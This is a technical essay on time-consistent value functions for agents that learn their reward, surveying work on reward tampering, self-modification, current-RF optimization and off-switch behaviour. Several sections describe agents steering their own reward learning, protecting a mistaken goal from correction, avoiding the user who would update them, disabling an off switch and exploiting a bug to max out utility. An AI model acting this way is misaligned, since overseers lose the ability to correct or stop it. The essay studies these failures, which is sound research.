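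These results usually also include a condition called consequentialism, which requires that once an event has happened, the agent's preferences depend only on what can still follow. A resolute agent violates this condition if it continues with a plan because of what the plan was worth on branches it can no longer reach. $V$ satisfies the condition because it does not depend on histories that did not happen, though it may depend on what the agent did earlier in the same history.

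### Episodes without an end

With a fixed number of steps, and finitely many actions and observations, some policy must be best. Wyeth and Hutter let $U$ score infinite histories, and then there may be no best policy. In their example, an agent receives a reward of $1 - 1/t$ if it first takes a certain action at step $t$, and there is no discounting. The agent should take the action eventually, but waiting one step longer would always earn more, so no policy is best. This differs from the case of the agent with the two-step horizon, which put off its reward for ever because it dropped the plan it had made.

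Wyeth and Hutter rule out such cases by requiring $U$ to be continuous, which means that two histories get nearly equal scores if they agree for long enough. In the example, $U$ is not continuous, because however long the agent has waited, it may still earn either almost 1 or nothing. If $U$ is continuous, a best policy exists.

Their other difficulty is the probability that goes missing when one of AIXI's hypotheses stops predicting. If stopping means death, a history that stops has its own score, and $V$ is again an ordinary average. Wyeth and Hutter also consider treating the missing probability as complete ignorance about what comes next, in which case the agent assumes the worst continuation. A policy that is best under this worst-case rule remains best at every later time, except with probability 0. This is because the rule is equivalent to an average in which each history that stops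 gets the score of its worst possible continuation, and that score doesn't change over time.

The two readings can still lead to different behaviour. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's environments, action 1 gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but half the time ends the interaction before the reward arrives. A reward at step $t$ has weight $2^{-t}$, so always taking action 1 has value 1. Always taking action 2 has value 2/3 if stopping means death, but 4/3 if it means ignorance, because even the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every step. An agent can be consistent under either reading, as long as it doesn't switch between them.

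### Learned rewards

An agent that is learning its reward function can use the same proof, provided it has a fixed score for complete histories. The complete-history value function, which Armstrong uses in *Reward function learning*, has the score

$$U(h_m) = \sum_R \rho(R \mid h_m) \sum_{i=1}^{m} R(h_i)$$

This is Dewey's average again, with the total reward of the episode under each candidate as the utility. In full,

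$$V(\pi \mid h_n) = \sum_{h_m} P(h_m \mid h_n, \pi) \sum_R \rho(R \mid h_m) \sum_{i=1}^{m} R(h_i)$$

The present step, $n$, does not appear in $U$. A complete history determines $\rho(R \mid h_m)$ and every reward, so its score is the same at every step. $V$ is therefore consistent for any $\rho$ that doesn't depend on the policy, even if the learning process is inaccurate or makes no sense. For example, the process could select the cooking reward whenever the robot has gone east an even number of times, and the agent would still keep to its plans.

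The standard expected value $V$ is consistent even if the agent can influence what it learns, as the robot with the levers can. The robot's best plan under $V$ is N, S, E, E, E. It cooks the pizzas, returns to the centre, goes to the lever that makes cooking its job, and stops. The table shows some of its options when it has cooked and is back in the centre.

| Rest of the plan | Final estimate | Total for the episode |
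|---|---|---|
| E, E, E: set the job to cooking, stop | $R_c$ | 1 − 4/20 = 0.80 |
| S, N, E, E, E: wash, set the job to cooking, stop | $R_c$ | 1 − 6/20 = 0.70 |
| S, S: wash, stop | even odds | 0.75 − 3/20 = 0.60 |
| S, N, W, W: wash, set the job to washing, stop | $R_w$ | 0.5 − 5/20 = 0.25 |

Going east is still the best option, as it was at the start. Although the robot has no more chores to do there, it goes because the final estimate also determines the value of the pizzas it has already cooked.

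This makes $V$ awkward for some learning algorithms. The value at each step is still the average of the possible values at the next, but the agent can no longer split it into a reward it knows now and a future value. When the robot cooks, it considers the two jobs equally likely, so the reward for that step seems to be 1/2 − 1/20 = 0.45. After the trip to the lever, the same step counts for 0.95. Armstrong concludes that Q-learning and Sarsa, two algorithms that correct their estimates after each step using the reward just received, cannot learn to maximise $V$ for a general $\rho$. A Monte Carlo method can, because it waits until the end of the episode to credit any action. A designer could also treat all of $U(h_m)$ as a reward at the last step, but then the agent would have no reward to learn from at earlier steps.

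*The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) describes agents whose rewards come from a predictor that learns from data such as human feedback. An agent plans by simulating possible futures, including the data it would receive in them. The agent is consistent if it uses the predictor to evaluate each future only after the predictor has been trained on all the data in that future. Everitt and Hutter call this a dynamic reward function, and it corresponds to reading $\rho$ at the end of the history.

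They also propose a counterfactual reward function, under which the predictor trains on the data the agent would have received if it had followed some default policy. This agent is also consistent, because the function stays the same from one step to the next. The function's definition mentions a policy, but the designer chooses it in advance, and it doesn't change when the agent compares plans.

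### Estimates that depend on the policy

Trouble does arise when $\rho$ depends on the policy the agent is choosing. Suppose a coin decides which chore is available. After heads, there are pizzas to cook, worth 1 under the cooking reward and 0 under the washing reward. After tails, there is mud, and the robot can either wash it, for 1/2 under the washing reward and 0 under the cooking reward, or stop. The learning process selects the washing reward if the robot's policy is to wash after tails, and the cooking reward otherwise, regardless of how the coin lands.

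| Policy | Score after heads | Score after tails | Value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| cook after heads, stop after tails | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| cook after heads, wash after tails | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Before the toss, the robot plans to stop if the coin lands tails. When it lands tails, washing is worth 0.5 and stopping is worth 0, so the robot washes.

By the replacement argument, including this change from the start should have added 1/2 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the plan's value, but it subtracts 0.25. Deciding to wash after tails also changes the robot's job after heads, which makes the pizzas worthless in that case. The robot ignores this loss after tails because the heads branch can no longer happen.

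$\rho$ can depend on the policy without harm if the dependence disappears by the end of the episode. For example, one rule has the robot count cooking as its job as soon as its policy is to end up at the cooking lever. This rule gives the same answer as the original one once the episode is over, and $V$ uses $\rho$ only then, so the robot's values do not change. The rule has the advantage of being Bayesian, meaning that the current estimate always equals the average of the later ones. Armstrong points out that no rule with the same final answers can be both Bayesian and independent of the policy, because the robot chooses where it will end up. Armstrong and colleagues avoid the issue by defining $\rho$ only on complete histories, without reference to a policy.

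### Two choices in the formula

Instead of using the formula for $V$, the agent could evaluate $\rho$ at another point in the history, leave out the rewards it has already received, or do both. Armstrong noted in 2017 that, in practice, designers often compute the value function from the running estimate. Standard reinforcement learning routinely ignores past rewards. There are three main alternatives to $V$. The future-regarding value function, $V_f$, counts only future rewards. The change-averse value function, $V_a$, weighs all rewards by the present estimate, and the volatile value function, $V_v$, weighs each reward by the estimate at the moment it arrives.

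| Value function | Where it reads $\rho$ | Rewards it adds up | Does the score of a complete history change with $n$? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $V$, complete-history | $h_m$, the end | from step 1 | no |
| $V_f$, future-regarding | $h_m$, the end | from step $n+1$ | yes |
| $V_a$, change-averse | $h_n$, the present | from step 1 | yes |
| $V_v$, volatile | $h_i$, when each reward arrives | from step 1 | no |

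The proof therefore covers $V_v$ as well as $V$. A "yes" in the last column doesn't by itself make a value function inconsistent, since the change might not affect the order of the plans. For instance, if $V_v$ added up rewards only from step $n+1$, it would leave out the same amount for every plan, because the history so far has already fixed that amount. With $V_f$, the amount left out depends on $\rho(R \mid h_m)$, which the agent's next moves may still affect, so some plans lose more than others. With $V_a$, it makes no difference whether past rewards count, but the weights on future rewards change whenever the agent learns something.

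## Leaving past rewards out of the sum

The future-regarding value function, $V_f$, is $V$ with the inner sum starting just after the present step, $n$:

$$V_f(\pi \mid h_n) = \sum_{h_m} P(h_m \mid h_n, \pi) \sum_R \rho(R \mid h_m) \sum_{i=n+1}^{m} R(h_i)$$

At the start of an episode there are no past rewards, so $V_f$ and $V$ agree on every plan. To see how they come apart, let $G_R(h_n)$ be the total that the candidate $R$ gives to the history so far:

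$$G_R(h_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} R(h_i)$$

Subtracting one value function from the other gives

$$V(\pi \mid h_n) - V_f(\pi \mid h_n) = \sum_R G_R(h_n) \sum_{h_m} P(h_m \mid h_n, \pi)\, \rho(R \mid h_m)$$

The last sum is the probability that the agent expects to assign to $R$ at the end of the episode. If the agent knows its reward function, there is only one $R$ and this probability is 1. The difference is then $G_R(h_n)$ under every policy, so leaving it out does not change the ranking of policies.

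When there are several candidates, each $G_R(h_n)$ is still a fixed number, but its weight may depend on what the agent does next. Take the two candidates $R_c$ and $R_w$, with past totals $G_c$ and $G_w$, and let $p$ be the expected final probability of $R_c$. The amount left out is

$$G_w + p\,(G_c - G_w)$$

Only the second term can differ between plans. It is the same for every plan if the agent's actions cannot change $p$, or if both candidates give the history so far the same total.

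### The robot after cooking

The robot with the levers starts with the plan N, S, E, E, E, worth 0.80, under both $V_f$ and $V$. After N, S it has cooked two pizzas and spent two active turns, so $G_c = 0.90$ and $G_w = -0.10$. The table shows the scores for its options from there.

| Rest of the plan | Final estimate | $V_f$: future rewards | Past rewards | $V$: whole episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
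| E, E, E: set the job to cooking, stop | $R_c$ | −0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| S, S: wash, stop | even odds | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| S, N, W, W: wash, set the job to washing, stop | $R_w$ | 0.35 | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| W, E, S, S: set the job to washing, wash, stop | $R_w$ | 0.35 | −0.10 | 0.25 |

Under $V$ the robot continues east. Under $V_f$ the order is reversed, since the cooking lever now affects only rewards that $V_f$ ignores. The robot changes its plan one move earlier, as soon as it has cooked the pizzas, but the old plan and both new ones continue with S, so its behaviour does not show the change until the third move.

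The two washing plans tie at 0.35, and a naive robot, which always follows its newest plan, may take either. If it washes first, the washing is then in the past as well, and continuing to the washing lever would subtract 0.10 and add nothing. So the robot drops this plan too and stops in the bottom room. It has done both chores without visiting either lever, for a total of 0.75 − 3/20 = 0.60.

If the naive robot goes to the washing lever first, the reward for washing still lies ahead, so it completes the plan. Its job is now washing, so the pizzas add nothing to the total, and it has been active for five turns. The total is 0.50 − 5/20 = 0.25, which is lower than its total for the plan it fails to finish.

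### Planning around the change

A sophisticated robot predicts all this. It can work out what to do by backward induction, starting with situations late in the episode.

- If there is no chore left, it will stop as soon as it can.
- If it has cooked but the mud is still there, it will make washing its job and then wash. It will do so even if it has already been to the cooking lever, because the past pizzas no longer matter to it.
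- If it has washed but the pizzas are still there, it will go to the cooking lever and then cook. From the centre this is worth 1 − 5/20 = 0.75.

So the robot must not cook while there is mud to wash. Going north first gives a total of 0.25. Visiting the cooking lever first and then cooking is even worse, because the robot would walk back to the washing lever and end up with 0.05.

The robot does best by washing first: S, N, E, E, W, W, N, N. This takes seven active turns and is worth 1 − 7/20 = 0.65. Washing earns nothing here, since the final estimate is $R_c$. The robot removes the mud only so that it will have no incentive to switch jobs later. The route E, E, W, W, S, N, N, N is equally good. On this route the robot sets its job to cooking, washes on the way back, and then cooks, which also takes seven active turns.

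| Robot | Moves | Final estimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| maximises $V$, or is resolute under $V_f$ | N, S, E, E, E | $R_c$ | 0.80 |
| sophisticated under $V_f$ | either route above | $R_c$ | 0.65 |
| naive under $V_f$, washes first | N, S, S, S | even odds | 0.60 |
| naive under $V_f$, lever first | N, S, W, E, S, S | $R_w$ | 0.25 |

Foresight recovers only some of the loss. The sophisticated robot spends two turns on the mud and one more because it has to visit the lever before cooking. It would therefore give up as much as 0.15 for a device that held it to the first plan.

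### Is it a sunk cost?

The robot that maximises $V$ may seem the irrational one. After cooking, it gives up 0.10 of reward to walk to a lever, though it has nothing to do there. *Reward function learning* lists this as one of the flaws of $V$ when the agent can influence $\rho$, because some of the agent's actions serve only to "justify" earlier ones. This looks like the sunk-cost fallacy, in which someone finishes a bad meal because they have paid for it.

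But the price of the meal is fixed whether or not the diner finishes it, while the value of the pizzas depends on the agent's plan and isn't settled until the episode ends. A sensible agent also has to take account of past rewards in some less peculiar cases, including some that involve no learning about the reward.

*It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) describes a company that assigns three workers to three tasks involving toxic substances each day for 30 days. Harm rises steeply at around 25 units of exposure in a day and at around 400 in a month. Apart from some random variation, the most skilled worker receives 17.5 units a day on the most toxic task. That is safe on any single day, but it adds up to 525 over the month. Who should do the task on day 20 depends on how much each worker has already absorbed, so a manager who ignored those doses because they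 can't be undone would injure someone.

*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) gives the example of an agent with two objectives, whose score for an episode is the smaller of its two total rewards. The agent first receives 4 on one objective, chosen at random with equal probability. It then chooses which objective gets another 4. If it takes past rewards into account, it can always choose the other objective and score 4. If it ignores them, it chooses the same objective half the time and scores 0, so its average score is 2.

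The cooking robot's score likewise does not split into a settled past and a future that its next moves decide.

This reply defends counting past rewards, but not the robot's visit to the lever, which is objectionable because the robot is choosing its own job. $V_f$ does not prevent this, since both of the plans it ranks highest after N, S include a trip to the washing lever. A robot that ignores past rewards still steers its learning, but only towards whatever makes its remaining work rewarding.

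### Learning one step at a time

Q-learning keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of how good each action $a$ is in each state $s$. When the agent takes the action, receives the reward $r$ and arrives in the state $s'$, the algorithm moves $Q(s,a)$ towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

Sarsa does the same, but uses the action the agent takes next instead of the best one. Both rely on the version of Bellman's equation that leaves out past rewards. *General non-linear Bellman equations* (2019) gives this version for single actions as well as for whole policies.

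This is why neither algorithm can maximise $V$ directly if the agent can steer $\rho$. If the algorithm uses the present estimate to score the cooking step at 0.45, the later trip to the cooking lever earns only two penalties, and the robot never learns that the trip raises the value of the pizzas.

A Monte Carlo method can maximise $V$ only if it credits each action with the whole of $U(h_m)$, including the rewards that came before the action. Many Monte Carlo methods credit an action only with the rewards that follow it, and if they use the final estimate to do so, they maximise $V_f$ instead. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a planner for agents with several objectives that avoids this mistake by adding the rewards already received to the simulated future ones before it scores the result.

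One experiment looks like a counterexample. Armstrong and colleagues used Q-learning to train an agent that could steer its learning, and it learned to do so. The agent chose between money, worth 10 if its job was banking, and a stethoscope, worth 1 if its job was medicine. It could ask its mother, who always answered "banker", or its father, who in this version always answered "doctor". The agent learned to walk to its mother and back before taking the money, which earned it a reward of 9.5, although a banker would have earned 9.9 by going straight to the money.

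Q-learning succeeded because the episodes end when the agent reaches the money or the stethoscope. Until the last step, the agent has received only the penalty of 0.1 a turn, which is the same for both jobs. In the formula above, $G_c - G_w$ would therefore be 0 throughout, and ignoring past rewards does no harm. If the episode had continued after the agent took the money, the agent could have asked its mother afterwards, and Q-learning would have had the same problem as the cooking robot.

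### Storing the totals

One-step algorithms work again if the agent's state includes a running total $G_R$ for each candidate, along with whatever $\rho$ needs to know about the past. For the robot, that is the lever it visited most recently. Every step pays nothing until the episode ends, and the last step pays

$$\sum_R \rho(R \mid h_m)\, G_R(h_m)$$

This is $U(h_m)$, so an agent that maximises its expected future payment now maximises $V$. The present state includes the totals, and the payment that depends on them has not yet been made.

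If $\rho$ also provides a running estimate, the designer can spread this payment over the episode, so that the algorithm has something to learn from before the last step. Let

$$\Phi(h_i) = \sum_R \rho(R \mid h_i)\, G_R(h_i)$$

and pay $\Phi(h_i) - \Phi(h_{i-1})$ at each step. Without discounting, the intermediate terms cancel, and the payments again add up to $U(h_m)$. For the robot's first plan they are:

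| Move | $G_c$ | $G_w$ | Estimate | $\Phi$ | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N: cook | 0.95 | −0.05 | even odds | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| S | 0.90 | −0.10 | even odds | 0.40 | −0.05 |
| E | 0.85 | −0.15 | even odds | 0.35 | −0.05 |
| E: cooking lever | 0.80 | −0.20 | $R_c$ | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| E: stop | 0.80 | −0.20 | $R_c$ | 0.80 | 0 |

At the lever, the robot receives a retroactive reward of 0.50 for the pizzas, minus 0.05 for the move. When it is in the centre after N, S, going on to the lever therefore earns it another 0.40, while washing and stopping earns it 0.20, so it keeps to its plan.

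Researchers who work on agents with several objectives have used this kind of repair for some time. As *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, a non-linear score makes rewards no longer additive, which breaks the Bellman equation, and algorithms of the Q-learning type may then need past rewards in the state. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, call the running total the agent's stock, and handle discounting by updating it as

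$$c_{t+1} = \frac{c_t + r_{t+1}}{\gamma}$$

Dividing by $\gamma$ keeps past rewards in proportion to future ones, which the agent now values from its new time step. For a wide range of scores, the best action depends only on the present state and stock. Ávila Pires and colleagues also trained a single agent to play the video game Pong to various chosen final scores, which they set through the stock.

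A learned reward can require more memory than this, because $\rho$ may depend on any detail of the past. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) encounter the same difficulty in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, which studies people whose preferences change as an AI system interacts with them. Once the designer has chosen how to score whole episodes, the problem becomes an ordinary MDP, but its states may have to include the history.

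Vamplew and Foale point out that the repair also has a practical drawback. An ordinary agent does not need rewards after training, but an agent that acts on running totals still needs them to update those totals. A robot may be trained in a laboratory where thermal cameras and motion sensors measure its rewards, then be used in a customer's home that has neither. Vamplew and Foale suggest training a model to predict the rewards, but the agent must then learn its policy with the predicted rewards too. In their two-objective example, the model would predict the average for the first step, which is 2 on each objective. An agent trained on the true rewards would then have no information about which objective was behind, and would score 2 on average. If it also had a safe option that gave 3 on each objective, it would do better to take that.

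The cooking robot avoids this drawback because it can calculate both candidate rewards from its own history. An agent would face the drawback if its candidate rewards depended on measurements that it couldn't make itself.

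## Judging the future by the present estimate of the reward

The change-averse value function, $V_a$, counts the rewards of the whole episode, but it weighs them by the estimate the agent holds now:

$$V_a(\pi \mid h_n) = \sum_{h_m} P(h_m \mid h_n, \pi) \sum_R \rho(R \mid h_n) \sum_{i=1}^{m} R(h_i)$$

Since $\rho(R \mid h_n)$ does not depend on how the episode ends, the agent can merge its candidates into one reward function before it plans:

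$$\bar R_n(h) = \sum_R \rho(R \mid h_n)\, R(h)$$

$V_a$ is then the ordinary expected value for the reward function $\bar R_n$. A designer could easily build such an agent without meaning to, by giving a standard planner the current best guess at the reward and updating the guess as evidence comes in. The agent makes each plan as if the guess will stay the same. When the guess changes, so does $\bar R_n$, and the agent may abandon its plan.

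### Levers in the rooms

In Armstrong's variant of the household robot, the cooking lever is in the top room with the pizzas, and the washing lever is in the bottom room with the mud. When the robot enters one of these rooms, it does the chore there and makes that chore its job. At the start the two jobs are equally likely, so $\bar R_0$ gives 1/2 for the two pizzas together and 1/4 for the mud, minus 1/20 for each active turn.

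| Plan | Score at the start (even odds) | Score after cooking ($R_c$ certain) |
|---|---|---|
| N, S, S, S: cook, wash, stop | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| N, N: cook, stop | 0.45 | 0.95 |

The robot sets out to do both chores. Once it has cooked, it is certain that cooking is its job, so washing would only reduce its reward by 0.10, and it walks into a wall instead. It values this outcome at 0.45 under its first estimate and 0.95 under its new one, so it ends up more satisfied than it expected.

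It could equally well have started with the mud, since S, N, N, N is also worth 0.60 at the start. It would then have stopped after washing, which is worth 0.20 by the first estimate and 0.45 by the new one.

A sophisticated robot foresees that it will stop after its first chore, so it chooses cooking and expects a reward of 0.45. It would disconnect the levers if it could do so by giving up less than 0.15 in reward, because its estimate would then stay at even odds and it would do both chores. This is why the value function is called change-averse.

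### An announcement the robot cannot influence

$V_a$ fails in the same way without the levers, when the robot can only learn its job and not change it. Suppose the owner already wants either cooking or washing, with equal probability, and announces which one right after the robot's first move, whatever that move is.

Under $V_a$ the robot again starts by planning to do both chores, which it values at 0.60, and goes north to cook. If the owner then says "wash", the robot carries on as planned. If the owner says "cook", it stops after the pizzas. At the start, it valued stopping there at 0.45, so it valued this mixture of the two outcomes at 0.525, less than the original plan.

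| Behaviour | Total if told "cook" | Total if told "wash" | $V$ at the start | $V_a$ at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| do both chores regardless | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| cook, then wash only if told to | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.525 |

A robot that maximises $V$ plans the second behaviour from the start and still prefers it after either announcement. (Washing first, and then cooking only if told to, is equally good.)

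The robots also differ in how they value the owner's announcement. Without it, the best plan under $V$ is to do both chores, which has a value of 0.60, so the announcement is worth 0.05 to the robot that maximises $V$. A sophisticated robot that maximises $V_a$ would give up as much as 0.075 to keep the owner quiet.

Information about the reward has no value under $V_a$, because $V_a$ scores every future with $\bar R_0$. If the announcement changes only the reward estimate, the best way to continue under $\bar R_0$ is the same whatever the owner says. By that standard, hearing the announcement cannot help, and it does harm if the robot later acts on it. Other information keeps its usual value, so a robot that maximises $V_a$ would still give up some reward to find out which room the mud is in.

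We can write down exactly what $V_a$ leaves out. Let $G_R(h_m)$ be the total for the episode under the candidate $R$, and suppose that the present estimate equals the average of the later ones, as it does in this example. Then

$$V(\pi \mid h_n) - V_a(\pi \mid h_n) = \sum_R \mathrm{Cov}\big(\rho(R \mid h_m),\, G_R(h_m)\big)$$

where Cov is the covariance over the endings that $\pi$ can lead to. It is positive if the agent tends to earn more under $R$ in the cases where $R$ turns out to be right, which is the whole point of learning the reward. The plan to do both chores earns the same total in every case, so its covariances are 0. For the robot that listens, they are 0.025 for cooking and 0.10 for washing, and these add up to the difference between 0.65 and 0.525.

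Armstrong had described this fault in 2015, in an example he called the naive Cake or Death problem. An agent gives even odds to two values, one linear in cakes and the other linear in deaths, and it can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. If it doesn't ask which value is right, it will cause the deaths, worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, it will do whatever the answer favours. Judged by its present even odds, baking the cake is worth 0.5 and causing the deaths 1.5, so asking is worth only 1 on average, and the agent doesn't ask. If it judged each case by the answer it would have received, asking would be worth (1 + 3)/2 = 2. Armstrong warned that the error is obvious in a toy model but easy to make unknowingly. In his version, it came from a seemingly harmless change of notation, which conditioned the probability of a value on the evidence so far instead of on the world in which the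 agent ends up.

### Freezing the estimate

One way to make $V_a$ consistent is to read $\rho$ once, at the start, and never again. The score of a complete history is then

$$U(h_m) = \sum_R \rho(R \mid h_0) \sum_{i=1}^{m} R(h_i)$$

This score doesn't change as the episode goes on, so the proof for the standard expected value applies. A robot with a frozen estimate is therefore consistent, but it learns nothing about its job and does both chores whatever the owner says.

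A sophisticated robot that maximises $V_a$ would choose to become the frozen robot if it could, because by its initial estimate the frozen robot gets 0.60 and its own later behaviour gets 0.525. A resolute robot already behaves like the frozen one.

Freezing the reward estimate is reasonable once the learning is over. The usual practice of training a reward model first and optimising it afterwards is an example, and it is consistent as long as nobody updates the model during optimisation. The designers then have to get the reward right before the agent starts work.

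### Current-RF optimization

Some researchers have recommended judging the future by the present reward function because they worried that agents would interfere with the program that computes their reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the intended reward function, which encourages the task the user has in mind, from the implemented one, which is software that the user can update and the agent may be able to alter.

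Let $\theta_t$ be the implemented reward function at step $t$ and $s_t$ the state. A standard agent tries to maximise the rewards it will actually receive:

$$\sum_{t} R(s_t; \theta_t)$$

It can raise this sum by changing the later $\theta_t$. Under current-RF optimization, where RF stands for reward function, the agent at step $k$ scores all future states with the function it has at that moment:

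$$\sum_{t > k} R(s_t; \theta_k)$$

$\theta_k$ is already fixed when the agent acts, and later versions do not appear in the sum. This is $V_a$ with the implemented function as $\bar R_n$.

The 2021 paper traces the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from the 2000s for a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including its goal. The program makes a change only if it can prove that the change is worthwhile by its present goal. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) calls the idea an elegant solution and describes it as scoring simulated futures by the "current or initial" reward function. Once someone updates the function, using the initial version gives a frozen agent, which is consistent and ignores the update, while using the current version gives $V_a$, whose preferences change with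 the function.

An agent of the second kind may spend part of an episode pushing rocks into a goal area and then, after an update, push them out again to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues therefore describe two versions of this agent. The TI-considering version (TI is short for time-inconsistency) is sophisticated, meaning that it plans around later changes to its reward function. The TI-ignoring version is naive and plans as if its reward function will not change.

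The difference determines how the agents respond to correction. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any intelligent system will try to preserve its goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the system's later versions still pursue it. Everitt and colleagues point out that this assumes the agent foresees how a changed goal would affect its own behaviour. A naive agent doesn't, so it lacks this reason to protect its goal.

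Their conclusions rest on three assumptions about the implemented function:

- It is private, so it influences the world only through the agent's actions.
- It carries no information about how the world will develop.
- It is state-based: the score it gives a future state doesn't depend on which reward function the agent has by then.

If all three hold, a sophisticated agent's only possible reason to influence its later reward functions is to preserve the present one. If the first and third hold, a naive agent has no reason to influence them.

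These assumptions can easily fail. If other people can inspect the agent's reward function, the agent may want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate. If corrections from the user reveal facts about the world, a sophisticated agent may provoke a correction to see what the user does.

### Rocks and diamonds

The 2021 paper illustrates all this with a small gridworld. An agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area, and at each step it receives

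$$\theta_{\text{diamond}} \times (\text{diamonds in the goal area}) + \theta_{\text{rock}} \times (\text{rocks in the goal area})$$

Each parameter is either 1 or −1. The user wants diamonds and no rocks, but the initial settings are reversed, so they reward rocks. If the agent steps on the user's square, both parameters switch to what the user intended. Each parameter also has its own square, and stepping on it flips that parameter's sign. The agent starts next to the user. It is not supposed to walk around the user or step on the parameter squares.

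Everitt and colleagues work out what an optimal agent of each kind would do:

| Agent | Treatment of its reward function | What it gathers |
|---|---|---|
| standard | sets both parameters to 1 | rocks and diamonds |
| current-RF, sophisticated | avoids the user and the parameter squares | rocks |
| current-RF, naive | doesn't avoid the user, leaves the parameters alone | diamonds |
| direct learner | visits the user as soon as possible, if it knows that the user's updates are trustworthy | diamonds |
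| counterfactual | predicts the function it would have had under a safe default policy | diamonds |

The safe default policy in the last row is to go to the user and stay there. The direct learner and the counterfactual agent use the other remedy, a learning process that the agent cannot influence.

The sophisticated agent doesn't tamper with its reward function as crudely as the standard agent does, but it still fails at the user's task because it protects a mistaken estimate of the reward. The naive agent succeeds, but partly because of the layout. It has no incentive to be corrected, and it receives the update only because the user is on its route and it has no reason to walk around them. If the user stood in a far corner, the naive agent would gather rocks for the whole episode, whereas the direct learner would go to the user. The naive agent would also have no reason to avoid a parameter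 square on its shortest route.

Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two versions depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. A learner that maximises $V$ can plan for updates before they come, but it may also disregard an update that it judges uninformative, perhaps wrongly. Everitt and colleagues suggest a combination, in which the agent learns in this way but ignores the possibility that its learning process will change, so that the user can replace a faulty learning process without resistance.

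An agent that maximises $V$ needs something like this because its consistency depends on keeping the same $\rho$. If the designers later find a mistake in $\rho$ and replace it, the agent's preferences change, and an agent that foresaw this would have Omohundro's reason to prevent it.

### Agents that can rewrite themselves

An earlier paper asks the same question about agents that can edit their own code. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, let the agent choose, along with each ordinary action, the policy or utility function it will have at the next step. They compare three value functions:

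| Value function | Scores the future with | Assumes later actions will come from | Response to self-modification | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hedonistic | the utility function it will have then | either policy | seeks it | a system that cares only about survival |
| ignorant | its present utility function | its present policy | indifferent | damaging itself |
| realistic | its present utility function | the policy it will have then | avoids it | resisting correction |

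One example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug in the interface lets the agent submit a command that sets its utility to 1 in every situation. For the hedonistic agent, using this command is optimal. With discount factor $\gamma$, it guarantees a value of $1/(1-\gamma)$, the highest possible, and the agent then has no reason to play well. The realistic agent does not use the command, because it predicts that its later self would stop trying to win. The ignorant agent also judges the future by its present goal of winning at chess, but it does not predict that the command would change how it plays. It therefore assigns the same value to using the command and not using it, and might do either.

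The paper proves that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts also chooses actions that are optimal by its first utility function. The argument resembles the proof that $V$ is consistent. Adopting a policy that would choose a worse action after some possible observation would lower the expected value, measured by the first utility function. Here too, situations that the agent never reaches don't matter.

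Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had reached a similar result for an agent that modifies itself only when it strictly gains by doing so. Everitt and colleagues drop that condition and show that a realistic agent stays safe however it breaks ties.

"Safe" here means safe by the standard of the first utility function. The 2016 paper notes that if that function is wrong, the agent will resist its designers' attempts to change it. If the designers intended the utility function to develop as the agent learns, the agent will want to turn itself into one that doesn't learn. The sophisticated robot wanted the same thing before the owner's announcement.

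The "ignorant" agent in the 2016 paper is the same as the "naive" agent in the 2021 paper, but the first paper treats it as a faulty design and the second as a possible solution. Both assessments are reasonable. The 2016 paper judged the agent by its initial utility function, tacitly assuming that this function captured what people wanted. In the rocks and diamonds example, the initial function is wrong, so an agent that fails to defend it does better.

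### Q-learning, Sarsa and the off switch

Whether a trained agent takes later interventions into account depends on the learning algorithm. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies environments in which the action carried out may differ from the one the policy chose, for instance because a supervisor overrides it. The reward function stays the same, but the agent faces a similar problem because its later actions may not be the ones it would choose now.

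Q-learning's updates assume the agent will take the best next action, so it learns the policy that would be best if nobody ever intervened. Sarsa's updates use the agent's next action. Langlois and Everitt call the algorithm Virtual Sarsa if it draws that action from the policy, and Empirical Sarsa if it uses the action that was carried out. They prove that Virtual Sarsa learns to ignore interventions, as Q-learning does. If Empirical Sarsa settles on a policy, that policy allows for interventions in later steps but not in the present one. Evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and keep those with the highest total reward, allow for interventions at every step.

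They tested the four algorithms in two gridworlds. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disables an off switch. In the other, the agent can drink a bottle of whisky on its way, which gives a small reward but makes many of its later moves random.

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | no | yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | no | yes |
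| Empirical Sarsa | yes | no |
| Evolution strategies | yes | no |

No algorithm both accepts interruption and avoids damage to itself, because the property that makes an agent accept interruption also makes it careless about damage. An earlier explanation was that Q-learning accepts interruption because it is off-policy, meaning that it learns about a different policy from the one it follows. That explanation fails because Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and behaves the same way. The behavior depends instead on whether the updates use the actions that were actually carried out.

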